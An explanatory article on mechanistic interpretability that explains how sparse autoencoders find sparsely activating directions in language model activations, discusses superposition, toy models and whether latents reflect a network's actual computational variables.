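# What Sparsely Activating Directions in a Neural Network Mean for Its Computation

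## What is a sparsely activating direction, and how is one found?

A sparsely activating direction is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that is present on only a few inputs. One such direction, in a 2024 language model, is strongly present where a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge and absent almost everywhere else. Research on these directions is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computation inside it. Researchers mostly find them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the internal activity of the network being studied. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies of the method in language processing.

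### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It does this in layers, each of which processes the output of the one before. Between layers, each token has its own list of numbers, called its activation vector at that point in the network. This list has between 2,048 and 5,120 entries in the models for which *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) provides SAEs.

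Two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper. In the same way, 4,096 numbers mark a point in a space with 4,096 axes, which researchers call activation space. Nobody can picture this space, but the same geometry applies.

Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step that one layer takes as follows, leaving out normalisation:

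$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output. Applying this step layer by layer from the bottom of the network shows that the activation at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. Since the activation is a sum of vectors, it is reasonable to ask which vectors were added.

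A direction is a fixed vector in activation space, usually of length 1. We measure how much of a direction an activation contains by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. For two vectors of length 1, the dot product is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

### Why researchers gave up single neurons

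The obvious way to divide a network is into the parts its designers built, such as neurons. A neuron is one entry in the hidden layer of an MLP, so it is also a direction along an axis. Early studies examined neurons one at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) connects this habit with the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which takes the single nerve cell as the unit of structure and function. A neuron's meaning would be clear enough if its value were high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and if changing that value moved the output towards or away from blue things.

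Many neurons, however, have high values in several contexts that seem unrelated, a property called polysemanticity. Attention heads, the separate units inside an attention module, have the same problem, and Sharkey and colleagues cite editing experiments which indicate that a whole layer is too coarse a unit. Geoffrey Hinton argued as early as 1981 that a network's representations need not line up with its individual units.

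There is even less reason to expect meaningful directions to line up with the axes in the residual stream. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special. To a first approximation, no operation on the residual stream treats any axis differently from the others, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the computation. Any meaningful direction in that space may therefore lie at any angle to the axes.

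### The premises of the sparse dictionary approach

The search for sparse directions starts from the assumption that concepts lie along directions, the linear representation hypothesis. On a strong reading of it, an activation is approximately a weighted sum

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

in which each $\phi_i$ is a fixed direction for one concept and $\alpha_i(x)$ is the strength of that concept on input $x$. A further assumption is superposition: the network represents more concepts than the layer has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, so the surplus directions must overlap a little. Small artificial networks do learn such arrangements under some conditions. Finally, few concepts are active at once. A sentence about a bridge is seldom also about immunology, Margaret Thatcher and a bug in a Python script.

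Barez and colleagues treat linear representation and superposition as hypotheses that nobody has rigorously proven, and list counterexamples to the claim that every representation is linear.

An example small enough to draw makes it clear why the approach needs few concepts to be active at the same time. Take a plane, which has two dimensions, and place three vectors of length 1 in it at 120 degrees to one another:

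$$a = (1,\,0), \qquad b = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad c = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Any two of the vectors have a dot product of −0.5. Suppose each vector stands for a concept. The activation is the sum of the vectors for the active concepts. To read each concept, we take the dot product of the activation with that concept's vector and apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

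| Active concepts | Dot products with a, b, c | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| a at strength 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| a and b at strength 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| a at strength 1, b at strength 0.5 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| a, b and c at strength 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is active, the reading is perfect even though three concepts share two dimensions, because the overlap produces only negative numbers and the ReLU sets them to zero. When two are active, each lowers the other's reading by half its own strength, so a concept half as strong as the other has a reading of zero. A better procedure than dot products could still recover the right strengths for any two. When all three are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel and the activation is the same as if none were active, so no procedure can recover the strengths.

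Concepts interfere with each other less in larger spaces. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.016, positive or negative. If 50 other concepts are active at strength 1, they shift the reading of a given concept by about 0.11, which is tolerable when the concept's own signal is 1. With 1,000 others active, the shift is about 0.5.

### The sparse autoencoder

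If activations are sums of this kind, the practical problem is to recover the directions from a large number of sums. Neuroscientists studying vision worked on the same problem in the 1990s, when they broke natural images into sparse combinations of basic patterns and compared the patterns with cell activity in the visual cortex. Such methods usually search for the best combination separately for each data point, which is too slow for a language model's activations. An SAE instead uses a trained encoder to estimate the combination in one step.

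In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, an SAE takes an activation $x$ with $n$ entries and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, produces $M$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each remaining number by a vector of its own, adds up the results and a constant vector, and so arrives at $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the loss small, averaged over many activations:

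$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The term $S$ penalises activity in $f(x)$, and the number $\lambda$ fixes how heavily it counts.

A latent is the rule that computes $f_i(x)$, together with the vector that the decoder adds when $f_i(x)$ is above zero. The $M$ latents make up the dictionary, and the average number of them active on a token is its L0. Many papers call latents "features", but McDougall and colleagues avoid the word so as not to confuse what the SAE has learned with the concepts that supposedly make up the model's own representations.

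Early SAEs kept L0 low by using a ReLU for $\sigma$ and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the values $f_i(x)$. Training could lower that sum without making the values sparser, by shrinking every value and lengthening every decoder vector to match. To prevent this, researchers fix each decoder vector's length at 1 or multiply each value by the length of its decoder vector before summing. Even then, an L1 penalty shrinks the values of latents that clearly belong in the reconstruction.

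Top-k SAEs avoid this by keeping the $k$ largest latent values for each activation and setting the rest to zero, with no L1 term. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, set values below it to zero and leave values above it unchanged. Their penalty is the number of active latents. Because this number changes in jumps, it provides no useful gradient, so training the thresholds requires an approximate one.

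Under all of these rules, sparse activation is a property of the whole latent, not of the direction alone. The dot product of an activation with a direction is hardly ever exactly zero, so a direction activates sparsely only because of the encoder's constant and cut-off.

### Reading and writing directions

Each latent has two vectors. Row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is its reading direction. The SAE uses the dot product of this row with the activation to determine whether the latent is active and how strongly. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its writing direction, which the decoder adds to the reconstruction. McDougall and colleagues initialize the encoder as a copy of the decoder, so each latent's two vectors start out identical, then let them change independently during training.

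A latent's reading direction can differ from its writing direction to reduce interference from other latents. Suppose two latents write along unit vectors 60 degrees apart, which have a dot product of 0.5. If one latent also read along its writing direction, its output would be 0.5 whenever the other was active alone at strength 1. Turning its reading vector 30 degrees away from the other latent and lengthening it by about 15 per cent gives an output of exactly 1 for its own vector and 0 for the other's. In a dictionary with far more latents than dimensions, no reading vector can be perpendicular to all the other writing directions, so the thresholds have to suppress the remaining interference.

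"The direction of a latent" usually means its writing direction, which researchers add to the activations when they steer a model. For example, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) add the decoder vector of a latent connected with refusals.

### Reconstruction error

The sum of latents, $\hat{x}$, never matches the activation $x$ exactly. Some experiments add the difference, $e = x - \hat{x}$, back after replacing an activation with its latents. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this at each of the 26 layers of a Gemma model, one of Google's openly available language models, so that the network with the SAEs inserted gives the same outputs as the original.

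The usual measure of the error is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. Allowing more latents to be active lowers this fraction. For two published dictionaries of 16,384 latents at layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 0.226 unexplained at an L0 of 38 and 0.186 at an L0 of 76. Doubling the number of active latents therefore explained about four percentage points more of the variance but left nearly a fifth unexplained.

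A different test replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ while the model runs and measures how much worse its next-token predictions become. One measure can improve without the other. When He and colleagues averaged over the layers of Qwen3-1.7B, they found that a higher L0 made little difference to the variance explained but generally improved the predictions.

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this training objective covers only reconstruction and sparsity. The loss does not measure whether a dictionary recovers a particular structure in the activations.

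### A latent from a published dictionary

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The Golden Gate Bridge direction comes from latent number 31,164,353 of the largest SAE. Nearly all of this latent's highest values occur on references to the bridge, such as a remark about the huge park next to it, an account of how guards protected it, a passage about travellers setting off to see it before sunset, and dialogue about a fort underneath it. The latent also has lower values on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and assorted monuments.

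Templeton and colleagues then gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several other languages. In each language, this latent had the highest average value of any in the dictionary. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text.

Training a dictionary produces vectors and thresholds, but not names such as "Golden Gate Bridge". To name a latent, people, or now often another language model, read the contexts in which it is active and describe what they have in common. *Qwen-Scope* describes a search in the opposite direction, from a text to a latent. Its researchers started with an English answer into which the model had mixed Chinese text, ranked the latents by their values on that answer, and found a strongly active one that they associate with the Chinese language.

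Most such latents do not simply duplicate single neurons. Templeton and colleagues took a random sample of latents from the 1-million-latent dictionary and calculated each one's correlation with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82 per cent of the sampled latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

### How large dictionaries are

Published dictionaries in 2026 commonly have tens of thousands of latents for one layer, and some have a million or more.

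| Source | Model | Latents in one dictionary | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million | under 300 on average |
| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 3 | 16 thousand to 1 million | 10 to 150 (target) |
| *Qwen-Scope*, 2026 | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 32 to 128 thousand | 50 or 100 |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 16 and 65 thousand | 80 or 160 |

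These figures are for a single dictionary, and a model usually needs one for each layer. The 26 Gemma dictionaries in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* hold 425,984 latents in total. However, Templeton and colleagues found that 65 per cent of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they were never active over 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million live latents.

Even those 12 million latents did not cover everything the model could write about. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them. The rarer a concept was in the text, the larger the dictionary had to be to include a latent for it. They estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would get its own latent only in a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

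## What about these directions remains unexplained?

An SAE is trained on the activations of one layer, without any information about what the rest of the network does with them. A latent that is easy to name may therefore represent a variable that later layers use, a by-product of some other computation, or a pattern in the text that passes through the network without affecting the output.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

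Critics of the method say a latent could be a feature of the activations, meaning a direction that helps describe the statistics of a layer's activations, or a feature of the model, meaning a variable the network uses in its computation.

Both ideas could in principle be measured. Features of the activations would be the directions that let one describe the layer's activations in the fewest bits. To find features of the model, one would draw a graph of the whole network, with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable contributes to another. The features would be the variables that make this graph simplest, with the fewest arrows and with separate groups of nodes for separate jobs. The graph test is much harder to apply, and its result depends on how one measures simplicity and how much error one allows.

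The two tests can disagree even when the reconstruction is good. The data may have structure that the network does not use. A dictionary may have a latent for each combination of colour and shape when the network represents colour and shape separately. It may also divide a curve at different points than the network does, or miss the one combination of neurons that represents the square of a number.

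There is also a more basic gap between a dictionary and the network's mechanisms, which are its weights, its nonlinear functions and the rest of its architecture. A dictionary divides up the activations, which are the inputs and outputs of these mechanisms, so getting from the dictionary to the mechanisms takes further work.

Researchers have no agreed definition of "feature", which makes it easy to miss the difference between a feature and a variable in the network's computation. Under an older definition, a feature is a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts and causally influences a concept. A structure can meet their definition without being a variable in the network's computation. They also caution that a direction that steers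 a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

### An example with parcels

Imagine a small network that works out the extra charge on a parcel. At one layer its activation has two entries, the weight $w$ in kilograms and the length $l$ in units of 10 centimetres. The next layer has two neurons, one for weight above 5 and one for length above 8, and the output is their sum:

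$$\text{charge} = \mathrm{ReLU}(w - 5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(l - 8)$$

Suppose that every parcel in the data contains one of four products.

| Product | Activation (weight, length) | Charge | Value of the "guitar" latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Umbrella | (1, 9) | 1 | 0 |
| Dumbbell | (10, 2) | 5 | 0 |
| Guitar | (6, 10) | 3 | 4 |

An SAE with four latents, one per product, can reconstruct these activations perfectly with one latent active at a time. The guitar latent adds the two entries, subtracts 12 and applies a ReLU. For the guitar's activations, (6, 10), this gives 4, and multiplying the latent's decoder vector, (1.5, 2.5), by 4 gives (6, 10) again. The SAE has four latents in a two-dimensional space, although the network has only two variables there and no superposition.

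If the products are equally common, naming a parcel's product takes 2 bits, while giving its weight and length separately takes 3.5 bits. The shortest description of the activations therefore uses products. But the simplest graph uses weight and length, because each feeds one neuron and the graph needs only two arrows. A graph with products as its nodes needs eight arrows to the same two neurons, because each product contributes to both entries.

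### Five claims about a direction

It is easy to slide from one claim about a latent to a stronger one. There are at least five:

- Information: the activations carry information about some property.
- Selectivity: the latent is active when a property that we can describe is present, and inactive otherwise.
- Influence: changing how much of the direction an activation contains changes what the network computes later.
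- Separate use: later components take the latent's value as a variable in its own right.
- Place in the account: the latent's value is one of the variables in the simplest accurate account of the network's computation.

The claims of information, selectivity and influence are all true of the guitar latent. The activation (6, 10) identifies a guitar with certainty, and the latent is active only on guitars. Removing the latent's contribution from a guitar's activation leaves (0, 0) and lowers the charge from 3 to 0. Adding the same contribution to a mug's activation raises the charge from 0 to 5.

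The claim of separate use is nevertheless false, because one neuron depends only on weight and the other only on length. The simplest account does not include the latent either. Weight and length are enough to calculate every charge, including the charge of 11 for a pair of skis that weighs 7 kilograms and is 170 centimetres long, whereas a list of four products has no entry for skis.

A direction's influence on the charge is especially weak evidence in this network, because pushing a guitar's activation far enough in any direction can change the charge.

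A direction can also have a separate use or a place in the simplest account without having both. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) presents a hand-built network that takes two pairs of inputs and determines whether they show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both don't. For the first pair, one neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Both have the same outgoing weights, so the next layer uses only their sum, which is the size of the difference between the two inputs. Neither neuron has a separate use, although each is selective and has influence.

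The next layer computes, among other things, the gap between the two differences and the size of each. The two sizes have the same outgoing weight, so only their total affects the output neuron. The gap has a different weight, so it enters the output as a separate term. Yet Geiger and colleagues' simplified account of the network has no variable for any neuron in that layer. That account is a circuit of three logic gates. Two of them each compare one pair, and the third compares their results.

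The circuit is accurate in an exact sense. Call the network $\mathcal{L}$ and the simpler account $\mathcal{H}$. We need a translation $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the account, and a translation $\omega$ from interventions on the network to interventions on the account. Then for every intervention $i$ that the translation covers,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

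We get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the simpler account. Geiger and colleagues call such a pair of translations an exact transformation, which is one of the most general definitions of causal abstraction. This is stricter than matching outputs, because the account must also be right about what would happen if we changed something inside the network.

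Directions can pass this test. In an earlier study, Geiger and others looked for the variables of the three-gate circuit in a network trained on the same comparison task. No groups of neurons matched the variables, but they found them after rotating the space of a hidden layer. However, they were searching for directions that fitted a circuit they already had in mind, whereas an SAE is trained without such a hypothesis.

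### What philosophers require of a representation

Philosophers have long asked when an internal state represents something, as opposed to merely varying with it. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns their answers into criteria for neural networks. She divides a network at some layer into an upstream part, which turns an input $s$ into an activation $h(s)$, and a downstream part, which turns $h(s)$ into an output. The activations represent a property $Z$ for a given task if they meet three criteria:

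- Information: the activations bear information about $Z$.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent $Z$ for some input.

The criterion of misrepresentation matters for explaining a model's mistakes. In Harding's hypothetical example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. Right or wrong, this explanation makes sense only if the activations can misrepresent a word's part of speech. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

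*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) draws finer distinctions. An internal state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that later stages could use, and later stages may actually use it. The signals leaving the retina, for example, contain enough information to identify an object, but in a form that needs much more processing. The problem with SAEs is closer to the opposite case, in which a state contains useful information in an easily readable form but plays no part in what the system does.

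Baker and colleagues also explain why information alone does not determine what a state represents. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Their activity varies with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and elements of texture, so if carrying information about something were enough to represent it, the activity would represent all three. Labels for latents are ambiguous in the same way, since several descriptions may fit the texts on which a latent is active.

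*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes Harding's criterion of use as requiring that representations cause the model's behaviour, which is close to the claim of influence. Harding's own wording is stricter, because it requires the system to use the information about $Z$ in particular, and an intervention can change the output for other reasons.

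*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to two other parts of the scheme. One is treating every representation as relative to a task, because a finding about one task would then support fewer general statements about the model. The other is the criterion of misrepresentation, which the paper leaves out on the ground that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself.

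The three criteria together don't determine which variables to choose. For the four kinds of parcel, "guitar" passes a simple test of each criterion. The activations identify guitars, the charges become wrong if we erase the difference between guitars and everything else, and the network outputs a guitar's charge for a mug if we replace the mug's activation with a guitar's. Weight and length also pass all three tests.

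Geiger and colleagues find a related difficulty in the idea of error. Suppose a network follows the three-gate circuit except on one input, where its answer is wrong. There is always a more complicated algorithm that fits the network perfectly, including the wrong answer. To say that the network misrepresents that input, we have to prefer the simpler account even though it is less accurate. So what a state represents depends partly on which account of the whole computation we accept.

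### Would a complete list of latents explain the network?

Some plans for SAEs assume that a large enough dictionary would fully describe the network, so researchers could check each entry for danger. These plans need two assumptions that go well beyond the existence of meaningful directions.

The strong feature hypothesis combines two assumptions. The first is the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks represent all of their variables as directions, whereas in the weak form they represent many of them that way. The second is that each direction has a single meaning, which a person could grasp by looking at that direction alone.

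Researchers have found many directions that track recognisable properties and change a model's behaviour, which is good evidence for the weak form. The strong form has counterexamples in small networks. Geiger and colleagues describe recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. They knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because nearly all searches look for linear structure.

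The assumption that each direction has a single meaning can fail even if every variable has a direction. Suppose a network repeats an internal step several times before producing a token, and counts the repetitions along one direction. This counter has an exact role, like a loop counter in a program, but its value corresponds to nothing in the text. People comparing the passages where it is active would probably find no common theme, and might discard it as uninterpretable. To understand it, they would have to know the procedure it belongs to.

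A direction's role may also depend on the circuit it is part of. In small language models, some latents appear to mark whether a noun is singular or plural when the model processes relative clauses, but the texts that activate them most suggest a narrower role. It is also unclear what counts as one simple meaning. "Dog" could be a single concept or a combination of breeds, and the word itself doesn't determine how a network should divide it.

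In *Styles of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked the assumption that a system can only know something by containing an explicit symbol for it. A chess player might move a knight correctly by looking up an internal statement of the rule. But the player must also apply that statement correctly, and if doing so always required another statement, the explanation would never end. At some point the system must be disposed to do the right thing without consulting a statement. Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit representation.

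The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations gave that move a better average result. The program records its choice, but it may not store the reason in any one place. Language models do not run an explicit search of this kind, so the example shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but not how much of it they have.

Published dictionaries have gaps. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could list some London boroughs that had no latent in the dictionary. The strong feature hypothesis implies that these boroughs have directions that a larger dictionary would find. But if some of the model's knowledge is tacit, such directions may not exist, and the model's ability to list the boroughs may instead come from several circuits working together.

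Finding a direction can show where a network puts the result of a computation without explaining how the network got that result. For example, a latent that is active on Arabic text might depend only on the Arabic alphabet, or on grammar as well, and we would still have to find out which.

Dictionaries are still useful, since one well-tested direction would be enough to show that a network represents some dangerous plan. But concluding that a plan is absent because the dictionary has no latent for it requires the strong hypothesis. Barez and colleagues warn against the same inference for any simpler model used in place of a network. Two networks can produce the same outputs with different algorithms, so a mechanism missing from the simpler model may still exist in the original.

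### Is a readable translation enough?

Some researchers argue that it doesn't matter which units the network uses, because a network has no human concepts and any description in our words is therefore a translation. A dictionary whose units differ from the network's can still show which information the network has. Adding up the effects of several latents can also recover the effect of a variable they share, and studying a computation at more than one level of detail is often useful.

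Defenders of the distinction reply that the same argument would justify going back to neurons. A layer's neurons describe its activations with no reconstruction error, and every direction in the layer is a combination of them. If any complete set of units is enough, there was no need for an SAE. If we have to study the later computation to learn how the units combine, then the real task is finding those combinations, which the SAE's dictionary doesn't provide.

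This reply is only partly convincing. Latents are often readable, whereas neurons are exact but hard to read. Knowing which concepts a network represents would be a considerable achievement, even without knowing how it divides them. The reply does show that completeness is not enough. The case for translation depends on how readable the latents are and what we want to do with the result.

Geiger and colleagues show how little an unrestricted translation can establish. They describe a variant of the three-gate circuit in which one gate computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Another gate still compares the first pair, but nothing uses its result. One can still translate the variant into the original circuit, where the answer depends on that comparison. In this translation, "setting" the comparison in the original corresponds to replacing the rules of two gates in the variant.

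They also discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and others that takes this to its limit. If we allow any translation between network and algorithm, a network that performs a task implements any algorithm for that task, provided the network is large enough to hold the algorithm and loses roughly no information between layers. In practice, the translations are so complicated that Sutter and others could not get even multi-layered reversible neural networks to learn them.

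Geiger and colleagues accept that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation lets us control the network, but they deny that this makes the algorithm a good explanation. That control would probably be enough if we cared only about one fixed set of inputs and outputs. Usually, though, we want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. For that, the algorithm's variables have to be part of how the system already works, so that new inputs set them to the right values.

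Some experiments support this. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others, who located variables in language models using only linear translations. These variables helped predict how the models would behave on changed versions of a task, in cases where other methods could fail. For example, if the task is to determine whether a price lies between two numbers, a changed version might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

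The parcel example shows the same difference. Products and weights predict the charge on a mug or a guitar equally well, but only weight and length give the charge on skis. A readable translation may therefore adequately describe behaviour we have already observed but predict other behaviour poorly.

### Whether there is one right description

Barez and colleagues ask what it means to understand a neural network mechanistically. Several mechanisms can be consistent with the same observed causes and effects, so better predictions will not always single out one description. When researchers label a direction "borzoi detector", or call an attention head a copier of the previous token, the label may reflect their own choices. They also choose the level of description, since the same circuit can be explained by how attention moves information or by decomposing its matrices into simpler ones.

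It remains unclear how confident we can be in an explanation when other descriptions also account for the behaviour, and whether researchers should accept several valid descriptions or expect to find a single correct one. Descriptions at different levels can all be accurate, as with the three-gate circuit and the network that implements it. It may therefore be unrealistic to expect agreement on a single list of variables, though this doesn't mean that all lists are equally good.

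Barez and colleagues suggest interchange interventions for the narrower question of whether an SAE or another stand-in has the same mechanisms as the network. A researcher sets a variable to the value it would have on a different input and checks whether the network and the stand-in respond the same way. The result depends on which variables the researcher exchanges. If we exchange whole products in the parcel network, the product dictionary passes, because every exchange produces one of the four activations it covers. The dictionary fails if we combine a dumbbell's weight with a guitar's length. The activation is then (10, 10) and the correct charge is 7, but with only the guitar latent active, the dictionary rebuilds the activation as (12, 20), which gives a charge of 19.

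## Does superposition explain why a network would have them?

The parcel network had two variables and two dimensions, so it could give each variable its own axis. A language model probably has far more variables than dimensions. The leading explanation of sparsely activating directions is that the network stores these variables in superposition, which works because few are active at once. If so, sparse directions exist because the network stores its own variables along them.

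### A toy model of storage

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training produces such an arrangement in very small networks. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, which play the part of the variables. Each number is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then restore it:

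$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction along which the network writes variable $i$, and the network reads the variable back with the same column. The constants $b$ can be negative, in which case they cut off small amounts of interference. Training minimises the squared error, with each variable's error multiplied by its importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

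Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent 20 variables in five dimensions, with each variable 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every variable was active on every input, the network represented only the five most important, each in its own dimension. As the variables became sparser, the network represented more of them, in directions that were no longer at right angles. The less important variables shared space first. A network without the ReLU represented only the top five, however sparse the variables were.

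Sparsity helps because it makes inputs with several active variables rare. If 20 variables are each independently active on 1 per cent of inputs, about 91 per cent of the inputs with any active variable have exactly one. When only one variable is active, the ReLU removes all negative interference, as it did for the three concepts in a plane.

Elhage and colleagues invented the variables, so they could compare the learned directions with them. Nobody has a list of the true variables for a language model.

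### When a variable gets a direction

The smallest case has two variables and one dimension. Suppose the first variable has importance 1, the second has importance $I$, and each is active with probability $p$. Elhage and colleagues compare three arrangements, whose losses we can work out by hand. If the network ignores a variable, its best guess for that variable is the average value, $p/2$. If it stores the two variables in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are active, and both readings are then too low by the smaller of the two values.

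| Arrangement | $W$ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Store only the first variable | (1, 0) | $I\,(p/3 - p^2/4)$ |
| Store only the second variable | (0, 1) | $p/3 - p^2/4$ |
| Store both, in opposite directions | (1, −1) | $(1 + I)\,p^2/6$ |

When two variables are equally important and each is active on a tenth of inputs, storing both gives a loss of 0.0033, while storing only one gives 0.031. More generally, let $p$ be the probability that each variable is active, and let $I$ be the importance of the second variable relative to the first. When $I$ is at most 1, storing both has the lowest loss if $p$ is below $4I/(2 + 5I)$. This threshold is 0.57 when the variables are equally important, but only 0.16 when the second is a tenth as important as the first.

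The losses vary smoothly with $p$, but the best weights jump from (1, 0) to (1, −1) at the threshold. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and they also found it in trained networks. They varied the second variable's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the share of inputs on which the variables were active from 1 to 0.01, training ten networks at each setting. Sharp boundaries separated the settings in which the network stored only the first variable, only the second, or both.

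Whether a variable gets a direction also depends on the other variables. Elhage and colleagues found that the directions for five equally important variables in two dimensions, each active on 5 per cent of inputs, formed a regular pentagon. When they made one variable rarer, the neighbouring directions moved towards its direction. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, leaving the rare variable with no direction.

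With many variables, the arrangements are surprisingly regular. Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each variable has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat W_i$ is the direction $W_i$ scaled to length 1. Three vectors at 120 degrees to one another, as in the worked example of overlapping concepts, have $D_i = 1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = \tfrac23$. In a network with 400 equally important variables and 30 dimensions, the values of $D_i$ clustered at a few fractions such as ¾, ⅔, ½, ⅖ and ⅜. These correspond to tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs, pentagons and square antiprisms (two squares, one above the other and twisted). Arranging the directions resembles placing electrons on a sphere so that they repel one another as little as possible. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this geometry is specific to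 their toy model.

The experiments with correlated variables matter more for interpreting a dictionary. When variables occurred together, the network tended to store them in directions at right angles to each other. With too little room for that, it placed the directions close together. With even less room, it merged two such variables $a$ and $b$ into the single direction $(a + b)/\sqrt2$ and discarded the difference between them. A merged direction can be sparse and easy to label without representing either of the original variables.

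### From storage to computation

A network that only stores variables doesn't compute anything with them. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute the absolute value of each input. An exact solution needs two neurons per variable, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 neurons are enough for 20 variables. Given 100 sufficiently sparse variables, a 40-neuron network shared neurons among variables and approximated the absolute values of more than 20. Many of its neurons had a large weight for one variable and small weights for others. Elhage and colleagues note that this resembles real language models, where a neuron often looks interpretable at its highest values and mixed at lower ones.

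Recognising a person by name requires a different operation, a logical AND. The network needs to detect both names together because the facts about "Michael Jordan" differ from those about "Michael Phelps". One ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two variables that are each 0 or 1, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. With one neuron per pair, a layer would need 499,500 neurons to cover every pair of 1,000 variables.

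*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron reads a random subset of the variables and outputs the number of active ones minus 1, or zero if none are active. Averaging the neurons that read both A and B shows whether both are active.

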